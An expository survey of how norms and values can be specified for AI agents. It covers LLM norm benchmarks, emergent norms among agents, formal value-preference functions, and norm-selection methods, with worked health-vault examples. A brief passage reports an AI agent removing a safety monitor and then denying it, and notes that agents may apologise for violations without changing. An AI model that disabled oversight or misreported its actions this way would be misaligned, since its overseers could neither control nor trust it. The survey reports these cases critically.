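The scores for text are about as good as the human ones. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, and one outside reader gave the same answers to 97.91 per cent of the questions about the written queue stories. Some errors on images probably come from misreading what happened, since praise is hard to draw and a few strips suggested a different story.

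But the test is easier than it looks from the percentages. Six of the eight questions are yes-or-no questions, and because of how the researchers built the variants, someone who never saw the stories could get three-quarters of those answers right by saying "yes" to whether there was a violation and "no" to the other five. The models did worst on the stories about punishing people who don't punish, with a median of 75 per cent across text and images. Those stories involve a norm about the violation of another norm, as does the duty to notify when it is a remedy for a breach.

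The stories also don't test whether models can follow a specification, because the models only had to recognise customs that appear throughout their training data, not apply an unfamiliar clause with an exception and a deadline. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher on the same stories, but higher scores wouldn't show that they can apply such a clause.

Permissions are also missing, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave them to future work. This matters because obligation and permission constrain each other. A model that answers that the coach must notify the patient should also answer that the coach isn't permitted to stay silent. Standard deontic logic guarantees this consistency, but a language model does not, and an etiquette test limited to compliance, violation and reactions can't show whether the model's answers are consistent. A better test would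 put both questions about the same facts in separate conversations and count the contradictions.

### The same words on different runs

A program that evaluates a formal norm always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt because it usually picks its words partly at random. Bădică and colleagues add that natural language is ambiguous, and that formal languages for agents were meant to limit the resulting misunderstandings. OpenAI's list of risks includes an example in which a user asks a model to clean up the desktop and loses all the files on it.

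The experimental evidence is suggestive but indirect. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, review several studies of language models in groups:

- Vallinder and Hughes had populations of identical models play a game about giving to one another. How much the agents cooperated varied between runs of the same model.
- Horiguchi and colleagues told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all of them cheated, and the agents that punished cheating were themselves punished.
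- Zhu and colleagues asked models questions that they could answer correctly alone, after listing several participants who had all given the same wrong answer. In many cases the models switched to the wrong answer.

The last result may be the most worrying for the health vault. If the coach's agent sees other agents treating the transfer of readings as routine, its judgement of whether the ban applies could shift, even though the ban's wording hasn't changed. None of these studies tested the objection directly, which would mean giving a model the same norm and facts many times and counting the different verdicts.

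Defenders of ordinary text can reply that people also read rules differently, and that formal rules only move the variation elsewhere. Two nurses may disagree about whether to set `emergency` to true, and the program will compute different answers for them. Random errors are also easy to reduce. If a model reads a clause correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right about 99.3 per cent of the time.

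This answers the objection about randomness but not the one about ambiguity. If a clause has two reasonable readings, the agent may choose the same one on every run even if the patient meant the other. A drafter who uses a formal language has to choose between the readings before launch, but with ordinary text the agent may choose during a transfer, when the patient can no longer object.

A model may also understand a norm without obeying it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Clearer wording is unlikely to prevent that, so some designers also want checks outside the model. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent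 systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose agents that talk to people in ordinary language but store each norm as a record of who expects what from whom and under which condition. A separate component would compare the agent's goals, plans and actions with these records. They have built the core of the agents but have not yet reported tests of the norms.

### Norms that nobody wrote

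Anagnou and Salge argue that definitions from normative multi-agent systems don't carry over to language models. Researchers in that field usually say a norm has emerged when a fixed share of agents, anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent depending on the study, has adopted a behaviour through a specified mechanism such as learning or punishment. This works when researchers built the agents and therefore know the mechanism. Nobody designed the way a language model picks up social behaviour from its training text, so a definition that requires a known mechanism can't be applied to it.

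They propose a definition based only on behaviour, with three tests:

1. **Regularity:** do the agents come to behave more alike?
2. **Social maintenance:** does the regularity disappear if the agents can no longer reward or punish each other? If it persists, did they maintain it in this way earlier?
3. **Multiple equilibria:** do different groups settle on different behaviour under similar conditions?

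Suppose that many coaches' agents share patients' readings and refuse to deal with any agent that doesn't. Sharing is a norm in this sense, even though every agent's prompt forbids it, if the agents stop sharing once they can no longer refuse to deal with those that don't, and if other groups of agents settle on keeping data private. A race between trading firms to be fastest fails the third test because competition leads to the same result in every market.

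Population size can affect whether a convention passes the three tests. In one experiment, groups of 24 model agents had to agree on a name for an object, and different groups settled on different names, so the convention passes all three. A later study found that above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same name. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words.

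The argument is persuasive about how norms emerge, but it is a weaker objection to specification languages, which describe what agents ought to do. Custard can find a forwarded file in a database whether a person or a language model sent it. The argument matters more for sanctioning the violation, because a sanction works only if the agent has a *stake*, something it acts as if it cares about and that others can affect. Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may respond to sanctions by apologising and promising to improve, without changing what they do. A fine on the coach's agent might produce only a polite message. A fine on the coach is more promising, because she has money to lose and can restrict or replace the agent.

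## Values as preferences over states of the world

OpenAI's Model Spec states its values in prose and relies on the model to apply them. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona instead define a value as a preference for some states of the world over others, which a program can calculate. This lets a designer measure how well a norm serves a value such as privacy or safety. The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on several choices the theory leaves to the designer.

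### Schwartz's psychology of values

Most of this work starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that people recognise across cultures. *SOLAR* (2025), which models how individuals trade values off, lists them in his four groups:

- **Openness to change:** stimulation and self-direction
- **Self-transcendence:** universalism and benevolence
- **Conservation:** tradition, security and conformity
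- **Self-enhancement:** power, achievement and hedonism

The values form a circle on which neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. According to Schwartz (2022), people are rarely conscious of their values until a decision brings two values into conflict, and the relative importance of those values then guides what they do. A patient may never have considered how much privacy matters to her until her doctor asks to share her readings.

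Formal models adopt Schwartz's idea that values are standards for judging states and actions, and that people rank them by importance. They mostly leave out his circular arrangement of values, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposing values conflict. Instead, they represent each value as a separate function, and two values conflict only where their functions evaluate particular states differently.

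### Scoring one state against another

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a transition system with states S. For a set of agents G and a set of values V, they define a preference function

Prf : S × S × G × V → [−1, 1].

For a given person and value, Prf(s, s′) measures how much the person prefers s′ to s with respect to that value. A positive number means s′ is better, a negative number means it is worse, and zero means the two are equally good.

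In the three-state model of the running example, the coach forwards the readings in the step from s₀ to s₁ and notifies the patient in the step from s₁ to s₂. For privacy, the patient might score the first step at −0.8 and the second at 0.2.

These scores should depend only on properties that are relevant to the value. For someone who values equality between women and men, equal pay is relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not. If Φ_v is the set of relevant properties, then

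Prf_v(s, s′) = f(P(s ⊨ Φ_v), P(s′ ⊨ Φ_v)),

where P(s ⊨ Φ_v) is the degree to which state s satisfies them. Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of f and P to future work. The simplest f subtracts the first degree from the second. The patient's scores then follow if s₀ satisfies her privacy to degree 1, s₁ to degree 0.2 and s₂ to degree 0.4.

This lets a designer record what is wrong with a coach who obeys all three clauses but mines the readings to sell supplements. If Φ_privacy includes "the coach uses the readings only for the patient's care", the mining leads to a worse state even though no norm forbids it.

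### Combining values and people

A decision usually affects several values and several people, so a designer has to combine the scores. The designer can first combine each person's scores across values and then combine the results across people, or first combine everyone's scores for each value and then combine the results across values. Both orders give the same answer if every step is a plain average, but they may give different answers with other methods.

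Suppose a vault provider wants to move the records of two patients, Ana and Ben, to a server at their local clinic. Ana thinks her records would be less private at the clinic than in the vault, but that her doctor would find them faster. Ben trusts the clinic more than a cloud company, but worries that its server will fail when he needs it.

| | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.4 | 0.6 |
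| Ben | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the designer averages over people but cautiously takes the lower of the two value scores. If she combines values first, Ana's score is −0.4 and Ben's is −0.2, so the group's score is −0.3 and the move is bad. If she combines people first, the averages for the two values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the group's score is 0.1 and the move is good. The results differ because combining values first keeps each patient's lower score, while combining people first lets Ben's trust in the clinic offset Ana's distrust. A specification therefore has to state the order of combination as well as the functions.

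Averaging over people also assumes that −0.4 means the same for Ana as it would for Ben. The model does not guarantee this, and someone who habitually gives extreme scores will have more influence on the result.

### The alignment of a norm with a value

Applying a norm to a world changes which steps are possible or where they lead. Sierra and colleagues define the norm's alignment with a value as the average preference change per transition, over all paths in the resulting world:

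Algn(n, v) = Σ_p Σ_d Prf_v(start of d, end of d) / Σ_p length(p),

where p ranges over the paths and d over the transitions in each path. The score belongs to one person, since it uses that person's preferences.

The privacy calculation for the running example covers all two-step paths from s₀. Waiting takes two days, so a coach who forwards the readings and then waits misses the deadline for notifying the patient.

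| Path | Total change | No norms | Duty to notify | Ban on forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait | 0 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Wait, forward | −0.8 | Possible | Possible | Removed |
| Forward, wait | −0.8 | Possible | Removed | Removed |
| Forward, notify | −0.6 | Possible | Possible | Removed |
| **Alignment** | | −2.2 / 8 = −0.275 | −1.4 / 6 ≈ −0.233 | 0 / 2 = 0 |

The ban scores highest, but its score is only 0 because it prevents harm without improving anything. To see what a norm achieves, the designer has to subtract the alternative's score from the norm's score. Sierra and colleagues call this difference *relative alignment*. Compared with having no norms, the ban raises the score by 0.275 and the duty to notify raises it by about 0.042.

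Adding the duty to notify to the ban gains nothing, because the ban has already removed the step in which someone forwards data. The calculation therefore assigns no value to a norm that matters only after a breach, unless the designer keeps the breach in the model. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, do something similar in a model of taxation, where some agents always try to evade and the authorities catch them with a certain probability.

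Because preferences here are simple differences, the changes along a path add up to the difference between the first and last states. A coach who exposes a file and then deletes every copy therefore gets a total of zero, the same as if the file had never been exposed. Montes and Sierra score each state between −1 and 1 and explicitly define alignment as the expected score of the final state. As alternatives, they mention averaging the scores of all the states on a path or taking the lowest score. The lowest score would reflect the temporary exposure.

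### Sampling, and a prisoner's dilemma with taxes

Real systems have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues draw x paths of length l at random, add up the preference changes, and divide by x × l. This *Monte Carlo* estimate becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

They test it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. Three norms tax the winnings:

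| | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 each | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 3 each |
| Graduated tax | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 3 each |
| Flat tax of one third | 4 each | 6 and 0 | 2 each |

The value is equality, which α may understand in four ways. The experiment samples 20,000 paths of ten games for each case. One player always makes the same move and the other chooses at random. These norms came out as best aligned:

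| α's idea of equality | α always cooperates | α always defects | β always cooperates | β always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller gap between totals | Graduated | Graduated | Graduated | Graduated |
| A smaller gap, if α's own gain is not lower | All equal | All equal | All equal | Graduated |
| A higher gain for α, if equality is not lower | All equal | All equal | All equal | Graduated |
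| A higher gain for α, whatever the gap | No tax | No tax and graduated | All equal | No tax and graduated |

The best norm thus depends on both how people play and what α means by equality. The last definition is plain self-interest, but it counts as a version of equality in the model because the model puts no limit on what a value can be about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) favours "thick" models that set such limits, for instance by requiring values to have a certain format or a connection to human practices. This would stop arbitrary goals from passing as values.

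The experiment is a weak test of the method. It reports only rankings, so readers can't tell how large the differences are. Some results also follow from the definitions alone. The first definition measures the gap as a share of the larger total. A flat tax reduces both totals by a third, so it can't change that share if the players start with nothing.

When both players choose at random, the paper reports that all three norms are equally good under every definition, because random play leads to an egalitarian society. The players do end up equal on average, but single runs still end unequally, and the gap counts the same whichever player has more. Suppose both players cooperate in one game and only one defects in the next. The totals are 15 and 6 without tax, a gap of 60 per cent, and 7 and 3 under the graduated tax, a gap of 57 per cent. If the players start with equal totals, the graduated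 tax should still score slightly better under the first definition.

### From an abstract value to a checkable property

Someone still has to decide which properties express a value. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents this decision as a *value taxonomy*, a graph with an abstract value at the top, narrower concepts below it, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. A concept can have more than one parent. "Equal treatment", for instance, belongs under both equality and social justice.

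Their main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. Its first users, a community of single mothers, understood fairness as balanced give and take, meaning nobody should ask for more help than they give. The app could check this by comparing a member's requests with the tasks she had done for others. But this measure could penalise members who kept volunteering and were never chosen, so a second property counts offers of help instead. A community that supports older people then found that balanced give and take was against its values, since many older people ask for help without volunteering. This community understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

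The general taxonomy contains all these properties, and each community gives each property an *importance* from −1 to 1. The second community set the importance of both give-and-take properties to 0 and that of dividing work evenly to 0.9. A parent's importance is the average of its children's, so it can't fall outside their range.

A system's alignment multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the system satisfies it, and averages the results. Suppose a community gives balanced requests an importance of 1 and satisfies them to degree 0.5, and gives even division of work an importance of 0.5 and satisfies it to degree 0.9. Its alignment with fairness is

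(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

Dividing by the number of properties can lower a community's score when it satisfies an additional property. A community that fully satisfies a single property of importance 1 scores 1. If it adds a property of importance 0.1 and fully satisfies that too, its score falls to 0.55. Dividing by the total importance would avoid this. The published property for balanced requests also needs correcting. It requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which rewards the greedy members it was supposed to discourage.

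For the health vault, a designer could split privacy into "the patient has agreed to each recipient" and "the patient knows who holds her readings". In an emergency, the designer might lower the importance of the first to 0 and leave the second unchanged. That would be a reason to require a notice after every transfer, including permitted ones.

Schwartz holds that values transcend situations, while Osman and d'Inverno let a value's content change with context. The difference is partly one of terminology, since Montes and Sierra allow for similar variation by keeping the value fixed and letting the goal that expresses it vary. Equality, for example, can be expressed as redistributing wealth in tax policy and as sharing the chores at home.

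Osman and d'Inverno also depart from Schwartz by not starting from his ten values. In a longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), they argue for asking the people concerned what they value, because new technologies bring new values and even firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia hold different ones. *Values in the Wild* (2025) gives some support to both approaches. It found 3,307 distinct values expressed by AI models in real conversations, many of them specific to a context, but all of Schwartz's values seemed to have an equivalent among them. His list may therefore be a good check that a taxonomy has left nothing out, though it is too general to specify what a vault should do.

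### Rankings and numbers

People find it easier to say which of two states is better for privacy than to say by how much. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) therefore defines alignment with a value as a *weak order*, a ranking that allows ties and can compare any two items. It assumes that each person has a numerical function that produces the ranking but is difficult to elicit. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the function and derives the ranking from it. Both papers also represent a person's overall value system as a weak order.

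The alignment formula averages scores, so its result depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose the patient's worst outcome is that an advertiser has her readings, the next is that an unfamiliar specialist has them, and the best is that no outsider does. One norm always leads to the specialist having them, and another leads to the worst and best outcomes equally often. If the outcomes score 0, 0.2 and 1, the second norm has the higher average, at 0.5 against 0.2. If they score 0, 0.8 and 1, the patient's ranking is unchanged, but the first norm now has the higher average, at 0.8 against 0.5.

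Osman and d'Inverno allow preferences to be given as numbers or as a partial order, in which some items remain uncompared. They note that people may find a partial order more intuitive to give, while programs calculate more easily with numbers, so they suggest converting one into the other. Converting a partial order into numbers has to add information that nobody provided, so it would be wise to check whether the preferred norm changes across several sets of numbers that fit the same order.

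### Are values comparable at all?

Some philosophers hold that values such as privacy and safety are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both. Suppose a patient can't choose between a more private service and a safer one. If she considered them equally good, making one slightly safer should lead her to prefer it. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that she isn't comparing two amounts of the same thing.

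Sierra and colleagues accept that their approach "eventually commits to commensurable values". They reply that it doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of combining them, and that even one system may score and aggregate the same values in several ways. This answers the complaint that the model imposes a fixed exchange rate between privacy and safety. But every aggregation function still returns a number, even where the patient has no view, so the complaint that there may be no such rate remains unanswered.

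A designer can keep the scores for different values from cancelling each other out by reporting them separately. Montes and Sierra call a set of values *compatible to degree d* under some norms if the norms score at least d on every value. However, a designer who applies the same threshold to every value still assumes that 0.5 for privacy is comparable to 0.5 for safety.

### Values that concern acts

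Many people think that lying is wrong even when it does no harm. The preference function can't express this directly, because it compares states and gives the same score to any two acts that lead from the same initial state to the same final state. The patient may end up with the same knowledge whether the coach or a journalist reveals the transfer, but the coach has been honest only in the first case. The definitions of values by the psychologists Schwartz and his predecessor Milton Rokeach also support the objection, because both include modes of conduct as well as end states.

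Osman and d'Inverno reply that a property can be about an action, such as whether the rules permit it. A designer can likewise make "the coach told the patient herself" part of the state. This works, but the model grows with every relevant detail of conduct, and the designer must anticipate each one.

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) instead define a value as a pair of functions over actions. One scores how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and the other how praiseworthy it is not to, each from −1 to 1. A prohibition promotes a value if the action is bad to perform and good to skip. This approach doesn't require simulating outcomes, but someone has to judge every action. Montes and Sierra object that earlier work by Serramia and others took a norm's support for values as given, whereas outcomes can be tested. However,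 only the link between norms and outcomes can be tested, because the scores for the outcomes are also judgements. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value.

### Which paths should count

The formula is easiest to fault for weighting all paths equally. In the hand calculation, three of the four paths without norms involve forwarding, so the score is calculated as if coaches forwarded data most of the time. Suppose instead that a coach has only a 1 per cent chance of forwarding data at each opportunity and, after forwarding, is equally likely to notify the patient or wait. Weighting the paths by their probability then changes the score from −0.275 to about −0.007.

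The score also depends on how the designer describes the actions. If she replaces "forward" with "forward by email" and "forward by upload", the number of paths without norms rises from four to seven and the score falls to −4.4 / 14 ≈ −0.314, although the coach can do nothing new.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the formula with a different weighting. They average within each path before averaging over paths, so a transition in a short path counts for more. For one path with a single step of −0.8 and another with four steps of 0, the original formula gives −0.8 / 5 = −0.16, while theirs gives −0.8 / 2 = −0.4. They assume that all paths are equally likely and note that nobody has yet tested their version empirically.

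Sierra and colleagues present equal weights as a simplification, since real transitions aren't equally probable. They suggest using probabilities where they are known, or giving more weight to important states or to the distant future. Montes and Sierra adopt the first idea. They simulate how agents behave under the norms and average over the outcomes, so common outcomes count for more. The designer then needs a believable model of how coaches respond to a ban, and records of past transfers could help to build one.

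## Choosing norms that serve values

Once a designer can score norms against values, a program can search for the norms with the best scores. Researchers disagree about where the scores should come from. In one approach, people declare in advance how strongly each norm supports each value, and the program picks the best combination. In the other, the program simulates a society under each set of norms and scores its final state. The two approaches can produce different results when a norm has a good purpose but bad effects.

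### Selecting norms from a list

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator with a long list of candidate norms. Some candidates *exclude* each other, such as a permission to cross a border freely and an obligation to register a passport there. Others are substitutes for each other, so adopting both would be pointless. A norm can also *generalise* others. For example, requiring all passengers to fill in a form makes separate requirements for locals and visitors redundant. A set of norms is *sound* if it contains no conflict or redundancy of these kinds.

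The regulator ranks the values and declares a support rate from −1 to 1 for each norm and value. The method then turns the ranking into weights. A value's weight is a random number between 0 and 1, plus the weights of the values ranked immediately below it. Each norm gets the score

score(n) = Σ_v support(n, v) × weight(v),

and a solver looks for the sound set with the highest total. It can also take into account what the norms cost and how many of the candidates they represent.

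The random numbers are meant to break ties, but they also determine the choice between values that the society has not ranked, so two runs on the same preferences can recommend different norms.

In the paper's example, an airport has five candidate norms: free crossing for everyone, passport registration, a form for everyone, a form for locals, and a form for visitors. Free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four do the reverse. The society prefers free movement. If the random numbers are both 1, safety has weight 1 and free movement has weight 2. Free crossing then scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each of the others scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the best choice is free crossing alone.

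The published answer combines free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors. It scores 0 and is the best answer only if the solver ignores demotion. The norms also conflict, because free crossing lets everyone cross without doing anything else. The solver accepts the combination because nobody listed that conflict, so the relations between norms need to be specified as carefully as the support rates.

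Another fault in the solver's formula is that it divides the value score by the total for all the candidates, which here is 1 − 4 = −3. Dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking, so a program that followed the formula literally would choose the norms this society likes least.

The selection problem is NP-hard, but standard solvers handle large cases. Serramia and colleagues ran 27,000 artificial problems without values, and the hardest took about 1.6 seconds with 500 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000. Problems were harder when few norms generalised others, because choosing a general norm lets the solver discard the norms it generalises. Adding values made little difference. With 5,000 norms, the median time was 199 seconds without values and between 191 and 227 seconds with them. That is fast enough for the intended use, sorting citizens' proposals on sites such as France's Parlement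 et Citoyens, where 11 consultations had produced 1,411 proposals by November 2017. But the experiments measured only speed, on invented norms, so they don't show that people would approve of the norms selected.

### Selecting with rankings alone

People find support rates as hard to provide as numerical preferences. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) therefore uses only information about which values each norm promotes and how people rank those values.

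They also argue that the earlier method favours values that many norms support. In a larger version of the airport example, free crossing scores 2, while a passport check, a security check and a customs form score 1 each. Together the three checks outscore free crossing by 3 to 2, although the society prefers free movement. This calculation again leaves out demotion. When demotion is included, each check scores −1 and free crossing wins. The bias does occur, however, when norms support a lesser value without harming a greater one.

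The replacement has three steps:

1. Replace each value in the ranking with the set of norms that promote it.
2. Rank the individual norms by how many of the top-ranked sets they appear in, and settle ties by looking at the next level down.
3. Rank whole sets of norms by how many top-ranked norms they contain, and settle ties in the same way.

Listing every set of norms quickly becomes impractical, since even seven norms give 128 sets. The researchers prove that a solver finds the same answer as a full listing if each norm in the lowest class has weight 1 and each norm in a higher class has a weight one more than the total weight of all norms in lower classes. In the airport example, free crossing has weight 7 and each of the six other norms has weight 1. These weights grow quickly. Ninety norms in ten equal classes need a top weight of a billion, so a long ranking could exceed the precision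 of an ordinary solver.

Under this method, no number of gains in lower-ranked values can outweigh a gain in the highest-ranked one. Even if patients rank privacy only slightly above safety, the method chooses a trivial privacy norm over a dozen safety norms that conflict with it. It also treats adding any norm that promotes some value as an improvement. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, by contrast, preferred minimal social laws because every extra restriction has a drawback.

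### Deriving the support rates

The same group's 2023 definition of a value includes one score for performing an action and one for skipping it, from which support rates can be calculated. An obligation's support rate is half the difference between the two scores. A prohibition's rate is the negative of the obligation's rate, and a permission's rate is a fixed fraction of the obligation's rate.

Suppose forwarding a patient's readings scores −0.8 for privacy and not forwarding them scores 0.6. An obligation to forward them then has a rate of (−0.8 − 0.6)/2 = −0.7, and a ban has a rate of 0.7. If a permission's rate is set at half the obligation's, it is −0.35. Deriving the rates this way keeps them consistent, because nobody can declare that both the ban and the permission promote privacy.

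The group tried the method on answers to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They weighted religion and permissiveness by the shares of religious and non-religious respondents, and used those respondents' opinions of an action to set how far each value supports or opposes it. The method recommended permitting adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. The result shows a danger of relying on declared support, because the formula turns average disapproval into a ban without accounting for the ban's effect on the couples concerned.

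### Tuning the norms of a simulated society

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) fix a family of norms with adjustable numbers and search for the numbers that lead to the best outcomes, rather than choosing among finished norms.

Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. In each round, the program sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40. Four norms, with 12 adjustable numbers in total, govern what happens next:

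- **Taxation** sets a tax rate for each group.
- **Redistribution** sets the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5 per cent.
- **Detection** sets the chance of catching each of the ten agents who always try to evade tax. It can't exceed 50 per cent.
- **Punishment** sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The designer must also define the values. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has everything. Fairness means that evaders end up poor, and its score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

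The search uses a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps 100 candidate sets of numbers, combines the better ones to make new candidates, and carries over the best five unchanged. Each candidate's score is an average over 500 simulated histories of ten rounds. Montes and Sierra ran the search with four goals: equality, fairness, the product of the two scores, and the highest possible value for the lower of the two.

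| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of being caught | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
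| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality tax everyone at similar rates and share the fund fairly evenly. They reduce the Gini index from about 0.33 to 0.025, but most evaders become the richest people in the society.

The norms for fairness take almost nothing from the poorest group and give it almost nothing back, so evaders who fall into that group stay there, along with everyone else in it. The group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the agents sharing the group's 2 per cent of the fund are honest. Few people would call this fair, but the score doesn't measure how the honest poor are treated.

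The exact numbers deserve little weight because the search stops as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9. The norms in the first two columns are therefore good solutions but not necessarily the best. For example, there may be no reason why the second-poorest group pays 29 per cent and the middle group 26 per cent.

### How much each norm contributes

A designer may want to know which of the four norms produces the result. Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of a team among its members. Add the norms one at a time, record how much the alignment score rises when each norm joins, and average this over every possible order. For a norm i in a set N, this gives

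φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ Algn(S ∪ {i}) − Algn(S) ],

where S ranges over the sets of norms in N that don't include i.

A simulation needs some tax rate, even if it is zero, so "removing" a norm means resetting it to a baseline. The baseline here leaves everyone's wealth unchanged, with no taxes, no detection, no fines and equal shares of the fund for all five groups.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product |
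|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Punishment | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

Montes and Sierra attribute nearly all of the equality to taxation. Their conclusion that the wealth gap shrinks as soon as taxes are collected is doubtful, because taking a similar percentage from everyone hardly changes the Gini index. The gap narrows because the money is paid back in equal shares, which the baseline already does. Redistribution gets little credit because the chosen shares barely differ from the baseline's. It would get much more if the baseline returned to each group what it had paid in.

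The zero for taxation in the last column is also uncertain. A theorem in the paper requires the Shapley values to add up to the improvement over the baseline. They do for equality and fairness, but for the product the improvement is 0.88 and the printed values add up to 0.83. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Even if the zero is correct, taxation could still matter, because a norm can help in some combinations and do equal harm in others.

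### Several values at once

Choosing norms for equality alone lowers fairness, but choosing them for fairness alone still gives an equality score of 0.60. Whether two values conflict can therefore depend on the norms. Choosing norms to maximize the lower score brings both to 0.74, but the scores don't show that the society then splits into a richer and a poorer cluster, with every evader in the poorer one.

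Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) object in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* that most work optimises for one value and treats agents as alike. They use multi-objective evolutionary algorithms to find norms that serve several values of different agents and of the system as a whole. Algorithms of this type usually keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all values. All four columns of the tax table would be kept, since each one that does better on equality does worse on fairness. People still have to choose among the candidates that remain.

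### The emergency clause under both methods

Suppose the vault's designer is choosing between a total ban on forwarding data and a ban with an exception for emergencies. The two norms are mutually exclusive, and privacy has twice the weight of safety.

If she declares the support rates, she might give the total ban 1 for privacy and −1 for safety, and the ban with an exception 0.9 for privacy and 1 for safety. The totals are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, so she keeps the exception.

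If she measures outcomes, she has to predict what coaches will do. Let q be the share of ordinary cases in which a coach falsely records an emergency and forwards the data. She could score privacy as 1 − 2q, and safety as 1 if specialists get the data in every emergency and −1 if they never do. The ban with an exception then scores 2(1 − 2q) + 1 = 3 − 4q, and the total ban still scores 1. The exception is better only if coaches abuse it in fewer than half of ordinary cases.

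The two methods agree exactly if q is 5 per cent. The declared rate of 0.9 therefore depended on a guess about coaches' honesty that nobody had to state or defend. Measuring outcomes makes the guess explicit, so it can be corrected using the vault's records. This is a strong reason to measure outcomes whenever a norm's support for a value depends on how people respond to it.

*A norm optimisation approach to SDGs* (2022), which concerns the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, gives a real example from policies against poverty. It reports that policies promoting equal opportunity have been found to worsen discrimination against the poor, because people who stay poor are blamed for it. Most people asked to declare a support rate would probably have said that such policies promote equality.

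However, the measured scores still depend on the declared judgements that privacy has twice the weight of safety and that one missed emergency in a hundred reduces safety as much as one abuse in a hundred reduces privacy. Declaring support is also still the more direct way to record that an act, such as breaking a confidence, is wrong in itself.

### What a simulated society can show

In the tax society, the designer specified both the agents' behaviour and the definition of fairness. The results therefore show only which norms score well under those assumptions. Montes and Sierra make clear that the results are not evidence about real taxes.

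The model assumes that evaders try to evade in every round whatever the penalty, so a fine of 85 per cent deters nobody and affects the score only through the money it takes. If fines deterred people, a high fine might let the government keep taxes low, or the government might rarely need to collect it. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society.

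*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) lets behaviour respond to norms. In its simulated traffic, successful norms spread through the population and unsuccessful ones die out, so the method ends with norms that are rational for agents to obey. Rational obedience is a useful further test for a value-aligned norm, because a ban that every coach has reason to ignore won't protect privacy. But it doesn't replace testing whether the norm serves the intended values, since agents may have good reason to keep a norm that benefits them at the patients' expense.

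Designers can also start from real data. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) models Barcelona using demographic data and policies that are in force or before parliament. The simulation links discrimination against the poor to rising wealth inequality. The data make the starting population realistic, but the link is only as credible as the modellers' rules for how discrimination changes people's lives.

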